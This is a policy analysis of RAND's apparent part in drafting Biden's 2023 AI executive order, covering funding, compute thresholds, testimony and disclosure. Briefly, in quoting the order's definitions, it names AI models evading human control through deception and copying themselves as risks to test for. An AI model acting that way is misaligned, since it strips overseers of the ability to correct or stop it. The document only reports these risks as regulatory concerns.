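Only one of the AI gifts, the $5.5 million from April 2023, clearly came before the drafting of the order. Biden signed the order on 30 October, about six months later, which gave RAND time to hire people and begin research. The April gift could therefore have supported staff who advised the White House. The biosecurity gift, from May, also came well before the signing.

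The October gift was almost twice as large as the April one, but it's much harder to connect to the text of the order. The foundation lists only the month, so the award could have come shortly before the signing or the day after. Either way, money that arrived in October could not have paid for advice RAND gave over the summer. Matheny may have known earlier that the money was coming, which would have let him plan and hire with more confidence, but there's no public record of when the foundation promised it.

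RAND may not have spent much of its new money by the time the executive order was signed. In September 2023, a month before the signing, its board held $25.5 million in unrestricted funds under the heading of general investment, up from $1.5 million a year earlier. The increase suggests that RAND still had a good part of the unrestricted money it received that year, though the accounts don't show which donors the increase came from.

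Open Philanthropy gave the other $26 million for AI after Biden signed the order, including $12.5 million after Donald Trump rescinded it. Open Philanthropy evidently wanted RAND to do this kind of work whether or not the order survived.

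## What did the order require, and how much of it had RAND proposed?

Section 4.2 of the order required developers of very large AI models to tell the government what they were training, how they protected it and how it performed in safety tests. It also required owners of the largest computing clusters to report them, and the Commerce Department to write rules for cloud companies with foreign customers. RAND had publicly proposed most of this between April and September 2023. It had also asked for much more, including a power to hold back dangerous models, which the order did not create.

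### The reporting requirements

Biden based the reporting duties of AI developers and computing cluster owners on the Defense Production Act. Their stated purpose, as published in the Federal Register, was to ensure the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI, including for national defence and critical infrastructure. The act lets the government demand information from companies, and the Commerce Department had long used it to survey industries that supply the military. A duty to report fits that power fairly well, but requiring companies to get permission before releasing a model would have been harder to justify, which may be one reason the order did not require it.

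The developers' duties applied to any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The order defined this as a model that is trained on broad data, works across many contexts and has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It must also perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically for powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model with these abilities met the definition even if it had safeguards, such as training to refuse requests for help making a nerve agent.

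These companies had to report, on an ongoing basis:

- what they were training or planned to train, and how they protected the process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and how the company guarded them, since anyone with a copy can run the model;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make it safer.

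The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, had 270 days to write guidance on red-team testing. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

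The order did not expressly require companies to run these tests, and it set no pass mark. A company could report an alarming result and still release the model without breaching section 4.2.

Companies, individuals and organisations of any kind had to tell the government if they acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster, and to report its location and computing power.

Biden based the cloud rules on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over foreign hacking declared in 2015. The rules built on an order that Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, to deal with foreign hackers who rent American computing power.

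The Commerce Department had 90 days to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have to identify the customer and disclose the training run. Some customers rent through foreign resellers, so providers would also have to get reports from those resellers and cut off any that refused.

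Further regulations, due within 180 days, would require resellers to verify the identities of their foreign customers. Resellers would also have to keep records of each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, phone number and the IP addresses used to access the account.

### The thresholds

Nobody can tell in advance exactly what a model will be able to do, so the order used training compute as a rough stand-in for danger. It told the secretary of commerce to work out technical conditions with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the director of national intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until then, these thresholds applied:

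| What had to be reported | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| AI models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing clusters | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

The model thresholds measure a total amount of work, like the distance a car has driven. The cluster threshold measures speed.

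Suppose a chip does 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of a leading AI chip in 2023. A cluster would need 10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 such chips to reach the threshold. At full speed, it would perform 10^26 operations in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days, compared with around 3,200 years for a single chip.

Real training runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 per cent of full speed, the same run would take 29 days. The cluster would still have to be reported, because the order's reporting threshold was based on theoretical maximum speed.

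Chip speed also depends on the number format, because AI chips process short, approximate numbers faster than long, precise ones. If a chip runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, 50,000 chips may be enough to reach the threshold instead of 100,000. The order counted integer and floating-point operations alike and did not specify a format, so two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether the owner of a particular cluster had to report it.

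The interim thresholds also left a gap in the cloud rules, which initially covered a model only if it both needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of 50,000 of the example chips would fall below that speed but could still reach 10^26 operations in about 23 days at full speed. A foreign customer could therefore have avoided a report by renting a smaller cluster for longer. An American company would have had to report the same model, because the model threshold didn't depend on the size of the cluster.

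The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one. A hundred of the example chips could reach it in under 12 days, so the rule could affect small biotechnology companies as well as the largest AI developers.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), a proposal for regulating the most capable AI models, made the case for using training compute. It argued that a compute threshold is simple and objective, and that developers know before training whether they will cross it. Computing power is also expensive, so a company that crosses the threshold can probably afford to comply.

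They acknowledged that a fixed threshold would miss increasingly capable models as better algorithms got more out of the same number of operations. They also acknowledged that someone could publish a model just below the threshold for others to train further. They suggested lowering the threshold over time by a formula, and setting minimum conditions for publishing models within a factor of 10 or 100 of it. The order did neither, though the Commerce Department could have changed the threshold.

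When Biden signed the order, the general threshold was probably higher than any existing model's training compute. Alstott had told senators six weeks earlier that 10^26 operations was several times more than any previous AI system had used. The threshold was aimed at the few companies that could afford to train the next generation of models. It would have exempted almost all other AI developers, though Cruz later complained that the order empowered officials to monitor "all companies developing, or even considering developing, an AI model".

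### RAND's testimony to Congress in 2023

RAND's testimony developed over six months from general suggestions into something close to a draft rule. On 8 March, Matheny gave a Senate committee eight recommendations for national security agencies. He said the government should treat AI hardware as critical infrastructure and consider tracking where it goes and what people use it for. He also recommended that the AI systems the government buys include privacy protections and watermarks that help identify AI-generated text and images. He gave no thresholds and named no law that could let the government require reports.

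Six weeks later, on 19 April, Matheny told a Senate armed services subcommittee that the Defense Department should use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. He suggested numerical thresholds for all three. He also wanted the department's contracts to require cloud providers to verify customers who train large models, and to require AI developers to protect their models from theft. The core of section 4.2(a), including its use of the Defense Production Act, was in RAND's public testimony six months before Biden signed the order.

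Open Philanthropy made its first AI gift to RAND under Matheny in the same month, so the gift probably did not pay for the work behind this idea.

On 22 June, Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the reporting proposal to the House science committee, with 10^26 operations as an example threshold for a training run. He gave three example thresholds in his written testimony but only this one aloud, according to Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*. He added that American AI projects should assess risks before training, and run safety evaluations and red-team tests before deployment. He now proposed his customer checks for federal contracts in general. He no longer mentioned the Defense Production Act, probably because he had chosen recommendations to suit a science committee.

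April's threshold of 10^27 and June's of 10^26 may have been roughly the same, because they were in different units. The April figure counted "bit operations", which depend on the length of the numbers involved. Matheny did not explain how to convert between the units, but if one operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, then 10^27 bit operations equal about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations. That is fairly close to the June figure.

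Matheny had also gone further than his written testimony. Anderljung and colleagues quoted him as saying, "I think we need a licensing regime". He wanted the government to be able to demand guarantees of security before deployment and stop developers from freely sharing tools above a certain size and capability. The order contained no licensing system.

In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, Alstott combined many of these ideas and added others. He raised the example threshold for clusters from 1,000 chips to 10,000. He wanted mandatory security for both clusters and models, and an independent assessment of whether a model threatened national security, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. Developers would have to assess risks before training, test the model at intervals during training and pass a safety review before deployment, and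 the government could hold back a model that failed.

He was explicit about that power when he answered senators' questions. He said that after checking a model "we can give a green light or a red light" to its release, according to the official record of the hearing, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023).

Senator Mitt Romney asked who in government should be in charge. Alstott replied that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, such as self-driving cars and medicine. But he thought no agency had clear authority over a model that would predictably get millions of people killed. He suggested that Congress give the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Energy, the Commerce Department (particularly its Bureau of Industry and Security) or a new independent agency. He plainly had in mind a stronger system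 than the reporting duties Biden ordered the following month.

| | Computing cluster | Training run | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, April | 1,000 chips | 10^27 bit operations | 100 billion parameters |
| Matheny, June | 1,000 chips | 10^26 operations | 100 billion parameters |
| Alstott, September | 10,000 chips | 10^26 operations | — |
| The order, October | 10^20 operations per second (about 100,000 of the example chips) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | Tens of billions of parameters, as part of the definition |

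The order's cluster threshold was therefore about ten times higher than Alstott's and a hundred times higher than Matheny's. A cluster of 10,000 of the example chips would need nearly four months at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, and a cluster of 1,000 would need more than three years. RAND wanted the government to know about many clusters that were too small to train the largest models quickly, and the order left most of them out.

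### Did the order capture "all six" recommendations?

Cruz claimed in his September 2024 letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in Alstott's testimony. His footnote tells readers to compare the testimony with the order but points to no particular passage in either. This is how they compare:

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Match |
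|---|---|---|
| Require owners of large clusters (for example, over 10,000 chips) to report them, secure them and verify anyone running a very large computation on them | Required reports above a much higher threshold. Did not require security measures. Told Commerce to propose checks on foreign cloud customers only | Partial |
| Require developers of models above 10^26 operations to protect them from theft and leaks | Used the same figure and required developers to report their protections, but set no minimum standard | Partial |
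| Have independent assessors review these models, with the option of holding back unsafe ones | Required developers to report red-team results. Created no independent review and no power to stop a release | Weak |
| Create a safe harbour in which companies and government can share safety problems | Created nothing of the kind for AI developers in general | None |
| Require sellers of gene-synthesis services and machines to verify their customers | Encouraged customer screening and tied it to federal research funding | Partial |
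| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length (for example, 50 base pairs) | Encouraged screening and tied it to federal research funding, but set no length | Partial |

The order contains none of the six recommendations in full. Five have some counterpart in it, and four of those are reasonably close. Cruz's claim is true only if "captures" means that the order dealt with roughly the same subject, and even then the safe harbour is missing.

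#### Security and independent assessment

Alstott wanted developers to have good security, but the order only required them to describe the security they had. A company with poor protection for its model weights could have met its reporting duty by describing that protection accurately. The government would have learned about the problem and could have pressed the company to fix it, but section 4.2 gave it no power to require a fix.

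The difference is greater for safety testing. Alstott's proposal would have had someone other than the developer judge the risk. Under the order, companies reported on their own models.

Biden did start some work that could have led to the system of independent assessment that Alstott wanted the government to set up. The order required the Department of Energy to develop tools for testing whether AI systems could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other security threats. It also required the secretary of homeland security to recommend ways of regulating models that might help people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, including possible requirements for safety evaluations.

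#### Gene synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence could be dangerous and who the customer is. Alstott wanted the law to require both checks, and to cover the benchtop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. The requirements would have applied to every seller, whoever the customer was.

The order promoted screening less directly, through federal research funding. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had 180 days to write a framework that encouraged sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and their purchases. Federal agencies that fund life-science research then had another 180 days to require funding recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from providers or manufacturers that followed the framework. A seller could decline to follow it but would lose those customers. A private laboratory without federal money could still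 buy from a seller that did no screening.

The condition on research grants probably gave the larger sellers a strong reason to comply, because so much American biology depends on federal grants. It was still weaker than Alstott's proposal, since a person planning an attack would look for a seller outside the system. The president can attach conditions to grants much more easily than he can impose a new legal duty on every DNA company, so the White House may have agreed with Alstott's aim and used a power it already had.

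#### The missing safe harbour

A safe harbour protects people from legal penalties for something they do under agreed conditions. Here, a company that found a dangerous flaw in its model could warn its competitors and the government without fear that the warning would be used against it. Alstott wanted companies and agencies to share these problems as they found them and then work on solutions.

The order had no such arrangement for AI developers. The closest thing, in section 8, applied only to health care. That section required the Department of Health and Human Services to set up a programme with Patient Safety Organizations, which collect reports of medical errors from hospitals and doctors. The programme would record errors that AI had caused, look for patterns and send recommendations to health care providers. Federal law already keeps much of what providers tell these organisations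 confidential, so the programme resembled a safe harbour. But it would not have helped an AI company that discovered its chatbot could help design a virus.

Two other parts of the order mention sharing information or advice. One set up a board to advise on AI safety and security in critical infrastructure, including how to respond to incidents. The other concerned the theft of AI-related intellectual property. Neither offered legal protection to a developer that disclosed a safety problem. The compulsory reports in section 4.2 went to the government and did not give companies a protected way to warn each other.

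#### A better comparison for Cruz's argument

Cruz would have had a stronger case if he had used Matheny's April testimony. Matheny recommended using the Defense Production Act to require reports on clusters, training runs and trained models, and section 4.2(a) did almost exactly that. Alstott's September testimony doesn't mention the act. The six recommendations Cruz chose mostly called for stricter rules, so his comparison makes RAND look less successful than it was on the central point.

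The similarities between the order and Alstott's six recommendations are mostly in section 4 of the order. None of the six matches the order's parts on immigration, workers' rights, discrimination or competition.

### What can a match prove?

A match shows that two groups supported the same idea, but not which had it first or whether either copied the other. For much of section 4, several groups had already proposed the same ideas, so the White House could have taken them from any of those groups.

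#### Earlier versions of the ideas

Anderljung and colleagues recommended many of the same things in July 2023, two months before Alstott testified. They wanted developers to register and report to regulators, check their models for dangerous abilities and let outside experts test them. They also wanted DNA companies to screen for dangerous sequences, and suggested that the government might eventually require licences. They gave 10^26 operations as an example threshold.

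The paper had 24 authors, including people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and a law firm. None listed RAND as an employer. By the summer of 2023, these ideas had support well beyond RAND, including among some employees of the companies that would have to comply.

The paper is not entirely independent of RAND or Open Philanthropy, though. It quotes Matheny's call for licensing, and its authors thanked Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended both of Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI gifts to RAND, and Helen Toner, who had worked under Matheny at Georgetown. A critic could reasonably take the paper as evidence that the foundation's grantees and staff belonged to a network in which these ideas were popular, but it's much weaker evidence that RAND in particular brought them to the White House.

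In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, also publicly promised the White House that they would test new models before release, protect unreleased model weights and share information about risks. These commitments already covered two of the three subjects on which the order required developers to report, security and red-team tests. They did not include the 10^26 threshold or a legal duty to report. The order told the State Department to encourage other countries to support similar commitments.

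Senators knew of some of the ideas before Alstott spoke. In his opening remarks at the September hearing, Romney said he had heard proposals for experts to test new AI models before release and for the government to track powerful chips. The two other witnesses also supported ways of detecting orders for dangerous DNA, according to the record from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. One was Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The other was Dewey Murdick, who ran the Georgetown centre that Matheny had founded with Open Philanthropy's money, so only Allen's support came from outside that circle.

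Both the cloud rules and the gene synthesis framework also had precedents in government policy. The cloud rules extended Trump's 2021 order, and the 2023 order, as published in the Federal Register, directed officials to draw on existing federal guidance when they wrote the framework. RAND may have influenced how these parts of the order developed, but the ideas did not have to originate with RAND.

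#### The 10^26 figure

The shared threshold looks like the best evidence of RAND's influence, because two groups seem less likely to arrive separately at the same number than at the same general idea. Matheny used it on 22 June, before the July paper came out. But the paper had 24 authors, who had held a workshop on a draft, so it must have been in preparation for some time. Matheny could have got the figure from people connected with the paper, or they could have got it from him. Or everyone may have been drawing on the same conversations.

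They could even have chosen 10^26 separately. If the largest existing models had used somewhat more than 10^25 operations, anyone who wanted a round number just above that would naturally pick 10^26. The match is therefore some evidence that the White House drew on the same circle of experts as RAND, but it doesn't show that RAND supplied the number.

#### The wording

One phrase in the order is closer to the wording of Anderljung and colleagues than to RAND's testimony. They listed "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" among the dangerous abilities that a model might have. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model refers to evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". Two people are unlikely to have both written this phrase by chance, and it does not appear in RAND's four statements to Congress.

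The paper's examples of non-experts designing biological or chemical weapons, and of cyber capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm, also resemble those in the order's definition. But the paper lists personalised disinformation too, which the definition leaves out.

Whoever wrote this part of the order had probably read the paper or something based on it. That person could have been a White House official, an outside adviser or a member of RAND's staff. Journalists later reported that RAND had supplied draft text, which could have included language that RAND had not written itself. Comparing published documents can't show who wrote this part or whether its language came through RAND.

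#### The timing

Alstott testified on 19 September, 41 days before Biden signed the order. Officials had probably settled many of the main ideas by then. If RAND staff were already advising the White House, the testimony may partly reflect what they had learned or proposed during the drafting. Matheny's April testimony is better evidence of RAND's original position, because it came much earlier and already included the reporting duties.

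The most useful clues would be details in the order that RAND had not already published. RAND's four statements to Congress contain no separate threshold for biological models, no cluster threshold in operations per second and no minimum network speed. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left narrow biological models out of their definition because they thought other rules might suit such models better. A RAND draft that contained these details and predated the White House's own would be much stronger evidence of RAND's influence than anything in Alstott's six recommendations.

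## What is known about RAND's part in the drafting?

RAND has confirmed that its staff helped the White House with the executive order. Politico reported in December 2023 that they had supplied "substantial" written drafts, chiefly for section 4, which contains the reporting requirements. RAND has described its help more modestly, as initial recommendations and, later, as technical expertise. No public document shows which clauses, if any, RAND first drafted.

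### What Matheny, Politico and RAND have said

The earliest statement came from Matheny, who acknowledged days before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped the White House draft it, according to a letter from Ted Cruz that the Senate Commerce Committee published in September 2024. Cruz called this an open admission but didn't quote it or say where Matheny made it. His source was a Politico article by Brendan Bordelon, published in mid-December 2023, about seven weeks after the statement.

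There is solid evidence that RAND helped with the executive order. As RAND's president, Matheny had some reason to play up its influence, but he is unlikely to have invented work for the White House days before everyone could read the order. RAND's spokespeople later confirmed that the organisation had helped.

According to Cruz's summary of Bordelon's reporting, RAND's "senior information scientist" and other staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Cruz did not name the scientist in that sentence, but Jeff Alstott held that title, and Cruz then immediately compared the order with Alstott's Senate testimony.

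Cruz's account is hostile and second-hand. He was trying to show that RAND had an outsized role, and "substantial" is the only word he put in quotation marks when he described the drafts. The rest is his paraphrase. He didn't say who had told Politico about the drafts, so it's hard to judge how much that person could have known. "Substantial" is also vague, since it could describe twenty pages of legal text or a single page containing the definition of a dual-use foundation model.

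Cruz is also the source for RAND's first reply, in which a spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz took this as an attempt to play down the work.

RAND replied a second time in 2025, after Trump had rescinded the order. A RAND spokesperson said in Fox News' critical profile of Matheny, *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. The spokesperson added that RAND's researchers had provided "technical expertise and analysis" to inform it, at policymakers' request.

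| When | Who | Claim | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Matheny | RAND helped the White House draft the order | Politico, as cited by Cruz |
| December 2023 | Politico | RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts, mainly for section 4 | Cruz's letter |
| December 2023 | RAND spokesperson | RAND made initial recommendations for some provisions | Politico, as cited by Cruz |
| 2025 | RAND spokesperson | Researchers gave expertise on request; Matheny had "no role" | Fox News |

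### How the White House wrote the order

Many people worked on the order, and Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, was one of the senior officials most closely involved. Three months after the signing, he convened a council of top officials from across the government, where agencies reported their progress, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

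Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny had brought into the White House, became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, according to the introduction to a podcast interview on Audioboom. He held the post for the last five months before the signing. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he said that he had more control once he worked with the chief of staff's office. He credited Reed, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Biden with giving his team political protection "at every turn".

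Biden took a personal interest in AI. *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024) reports that in March 2023 Prabhakar, who ran the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, brought a laptop into the Oval Office to show him what AI could do. Months of meetings followed before the drafting began. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that the Cabinet and Biden's council of science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings. Biden also questioned technology executives and campaigners, and in June he told a group of advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed.

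Reed told the two reporters that Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard how software can clone a voice from a three-second sample. These demonstrations led Biden to give priority to labels and watermarks for AI-generated content. Reed also recalled that at Camp David he and Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Biden's worry about AI escaping human control therefore did not depend on a think tank. But Reed's account does not suggest that Biden had views on how many operations should trigger a report.

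#### Companies, departments and campaigners

The officials could start from the voluntary commitments of July 2023, which the White House had negotiated itself and 15 companies eventually made. Boak and O'Brien described the order as building on these commitments, so some of section 4 had a precedent in them.

Departments also contributed to the order. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023, ABC News) reports that Biden urged his secretaries at a Cabinet meeting that autumn to work together on recommendations, and that Commerce and Homeland Security took the lead on those about national security. RAND's spokesperson didn't identify the "policymakers" who asked for its help. They could have been in either department, since RAND had worked for both, or in the White House.

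How the government asked for RAND's help bears on who paid for it. If a department asked through an existing contract, taxpayers probably covered the researchers' time. If a White House official just phoned Alstott, RAND may have used its own money, which in 2023 included Open Philanthropy's gifts. The second possibility is plausible because the White House sponsors none of RAND's federal research centres.

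Labour and civil rights groups pressed the White House to deal with harms that AI was already causing. The American Civil Liberties Union was among those that met officials. ReNika Moore, who directed its racial justice programme, said it wanted to hold "the tech industry and tech billionaires accountable". The order's sections on workers' rights and discrimination cover the subjects these groups raised.

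In June, Biden raised AI with Barack Obama by phone and over lunch. At Biden's request, Obama joined several conversations with Reed, Sullivan and the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, according to the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months*. Obama also met AI executives, academics, campaigners and congressional leaders, including Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Vice President Kamala Harris and other senior advisers worked on a framework over the summer.

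Aides told ABC that Obama had "helped draft" the policy, but they described meetings, phone calls and advice, not writing clauses. People in Washington evidently use "helped draft" loosely, which is a reason for caution about Matheny's reported statement that RAND had helped with the drafting. Politico's claim about RAND is more specific because it concerns written text.

#### The final weeks

Zients remembered Biden saying, "We can't move at a normal government pace", but an unnamed White House official told ABC that Biden had asked his advisers to take the time they needed. The work took months. On Thursday 26 October, Biden and his aides reviewed and finalised the text in the Oval Office, in a meeting planned for 30 minutes that lasted 70.

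Pirate Wires, a technology news site, cites the Brookings Institution for the claim that the 2023 order was the longest executive order ever written. The site also doubts that everyone who wrote Biden's AI policy agreed on how much priority to give American leadership.

Buchanan rejected a similar criticism in December 2024, when Gregory Allen interviewed him at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). A panellist had just suggested that the 2023 order and a later memorandum on AI and national security read like the work of two different administrations. Buchanan replied that the administration's AI policy "was written by the same people", according to CSIS's transcript of the event, *International AI Policy* (2024). He presented the order as a more concrete version of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding paper that the White House science office published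 before ChatGPT came out.

That explains the origin of much of the order, including its concern with health care, hiring and housing. It doesn't explain the reporting requirements, and Buchanan said the order contained some national security "but not a ton". He said "the same people" to defend the policy's consistency, so the phrase isn't evidence about whether outsiders sent those people draft text.

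### Do the accounts conflict?

Politico's account and RAND's replies could all be true of the same few documents. For example, if Alstott's team sent the White House eight pages of proposed language for a reporting rule in July, and officials spent the next three months rewriting it, Politico could fairly call those pages a substantial written draft. RAND could fairly call them initial recommendations for some provisions, because they arrived early and dealt with part of one section out of thirteen. The researchers would also have been supplying technical expertise on request.

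"Substantial" refers to how much RAND wrote, "initial" to when it did so, and "in response to requests" to who started the conversation. These descriptions would contradict each other only if RAND had denied that its staff wrote any draft text. Neither of the two replies, as Cruz and Fox News reported them, contains such a denial.

RAND's language became vaguer over time. "Recommendations for some provisions" at least refers to particular parts of the order, but someone who read only the 2025 reply would probably imagine a few briefings and not guess that anybody at RAND had written any of the order. RAND had a reason to sound modest by then, because the same spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny and RAND wanted to help the Trump administration shape its own policies. Whoever spoke to Politico may have had reasons to exaggerate, so neither side's wording is strong evidence of how much RAND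 wrote.

The statement that Matheny had "no role" is consistent with his earlier acknowledgement if he was speaking for RAND as its president and had left the drafting to Alstott and other staff. But the statement is true only in a narrow sense, because he had publicly argued for the order's central reporting rule six months before Biden signed it.

### Ordinary help, or influence through the first draft?

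People who accept the same facts disagree about RAND's role. Some think it did what governments routinely ask research organisations to do, while others think it gained unusual power over the order because it wrote text before anyone else did.

#### The case for ordinary help

Few officials know how to define a large training run or measure a computing cluster. A mistake in either could leave out models the government cares about or apply the rules to thousands of companies unnecessarily. RAND exists to supply this kind of knowledge, and it would be strange for the White House to write such rules without asking anyone who had it.

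Officials also had plenty of chances to change or reject what RAND sent. Under a rule dating from 1962, a proposed executive order goes to the president's budget office and then to the Justice Department, whose lawyers check its form and legality. Departments comment on the parts that affect them. Biden reviewed the AI order with his aides.

The final text left out the strongest measures that Matheny and Alstott had called for in public, which suggests that officials used their own judgement. Section 4 would have been much tougher if RAND had controlled the drafting.

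The White House also did not need RAND to tell it that computing power mattered. Buchanan, the president's AI adviser, told ChinaTalk that he had argued in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 that AI policy should focus on computing power rather than data. He and a few colleagues then spent 2021 and 2022 preparing limits on chip exports to China on the same grounds. By the time Matheny's staff sent anything, he had believed in their basic approach for about three years.

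#### The case for influence

Whoever writes the first draft makes many small decisions that later readers never revisit. Someone drafting a reporting rule has to decide which models it covers, where to set the threshold and which law to rely on. Reviewers usually correct the draft they are given and rarely ask whether a different kind of rule would be better. If a draft requires companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, for example, reviewers are likely to debate that number.

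Time pressure increases this advantage. An official whose president wants work done faster than the government normally manages will welcome usable text, especially on a subject that few colleagues understand well enough to challenge it. The Oval Office review was also too short for a close check of the details. It lasted 70 minutes and covered 36 pages, which allowed less than two minutes a page even if everyone only read.

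RAND's role also differed from that of the other outsiders. The ACLU and Obama both had meetings, and Obama also had influence with the president, but news reports of their involvement don't describe either one submitting draft clauses. If Politico was right, RAND did submit draft clauses, for the part of the order with the most force against private companies.

Officials tend to ask people they know, which weakens the defence that RAND acted "in response to requests". Buchanan, whom Matheny had recruited, had held the same title at the National Security Council as Alstott. An equally expert group without such connections might never have been asked.

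Fox News quotes a talk Matheny gave to an effective altruism forum in 2017, while he was at IARPA. He said even "fairly junior positions" in government could carry great influence, and he described contractors and think tank experts as "another way you can have an influence on the government". An unnamed former Defense Department official told Fox News that Matheny had since acted on every part of this plan. RAND's spokesperson answered that Matheny simply wants talented young people to consider public service, and that RAND does not approach AI as an "existential threat".

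The talk is good evidence that Matheny saw think tanks as a way to change policy. It is much weaker evidence about 2023, since almost everyone who works at a think tank hopes to change policy. Fox News also tried to find effective altruism's ideas in the order itself and quoted a line saying that society must reduce AI's risks to enjoy its benefits, but hardly anyone would disagree with that. The same opening passage in the Federal Register warns of fraud, discrimination and lost jobs, which effective altruists are more often accused of neglecting.

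#### Where the evidence points

RAND probably influenced the reporting requirements more than an ordinary consultation would have allowed. Matheny had publicly proposed the central rule, and his staff then reportedly wrote drafts for the section that contained it. Even RAND's own word, "recommendations", means advice about what the order should do, which is more than checking calculations. But the omissions are strong evidence against the idea that RAND wrote section 4 and the White House merely signed it. The evidence for RAND's help mainly concerns that one section, so the claim that "RAND wrote Biden's AI order" is wrong on any reading.

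Which of the two readings is right depends mostly on what the White House asked for. An official might have written to Alstott, "We've decided to make companies report very large training runs. What threshold should we use?" An answer to that, however long, would be technical help. Or the official might have asked, "What should we do about the most powerful models?" If RAND replied to that with a finished reporting scheme, it chose the policy as well as the details. RAND's statement that it responded to requests is consistent with both.

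### The missing records

The most useful evidence would be the request itself, RAND's drafts with their dates, and any outline the White House had before receiving them, but none of this is public. No public email, meeting note or edited draft shows who wrote a particular clause. In 2024, Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to identify everyone who had worked on the order.

The only later release of government records that involves these people is the Washington Examiner's set about Buchanan's hiring. Matheny left the White House in June 2022, more than a year before Biden signed the order, so records from his time there can show how he knew the officials involved but not what RAND later sent them.

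More could come out, though probably not soon. The Presidential Records Act closes a president's records to public requests for five years after he leaves office, and lets him restrict confidential advice for up to twelve. Biden's records are therefore closed until January 2030. RAND is a private organisation, so the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover its files. Commerce and Homeland Security may well have copies of drafts that circulated during the summer of 2023, and anyone can request those now. But the Freedom of Information Act lets departments withhold drafts and advice that officials used to reach a decision, and RAND is supposed to have written material of that kind.

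## Was the funding disclosed, and did any rule require it?

Open Philanthropy published its gifts to RAND on its website, with the sums and the name of the person who recommended them. RAND thanked the foundation on a fundraising page in May 2023. But RAND staff named no donor in their statements to Senate committees that March and September, and RAND has credited unnamed "supporters" in its AI reports. None of the main disclosure rules required RAND to name the foundation to the public or to Congress, though the rules for federal research centres may have required it to tell the departments that sponsor its centres.

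### The public

Open Philanthropy published a page on each of its 2023 AI gifts to RAND and said there what Matheny had chosen to spend the money on. Good Ventures also listed the gifts, for example in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*.

The pages give the month of each award but not their own publication dates, which have to come from other evidence. The best evidence for the April gift is Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published on 13 October 2023. The best evidence for the October gift is a footnote in Ted Cruz's letter to RAND, which the Senate Commerce Committee published.

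| Gift | Public no later than | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023, AI | 13 October 2023 | Politico reported it |
| May 2023, biosecurity | 13 October 2023 | Politico reported it |
| October 2023, AI | 21 June 2024 | Cruz's staff cited the page as visited that day |

The April page probably existed before Politico's article, which described the gift much as the page does. The gift was therefore public at least 17 days before Biden signed the order. The page may not have existed by late May, since RAND wasn't on the list of newly announced grants in a 25 May newsletter (Open Philanthropy, 2023), but that list was only a selection. It is unclear whether officials could have looked up the gift during the summer, when much of the order was drafted.

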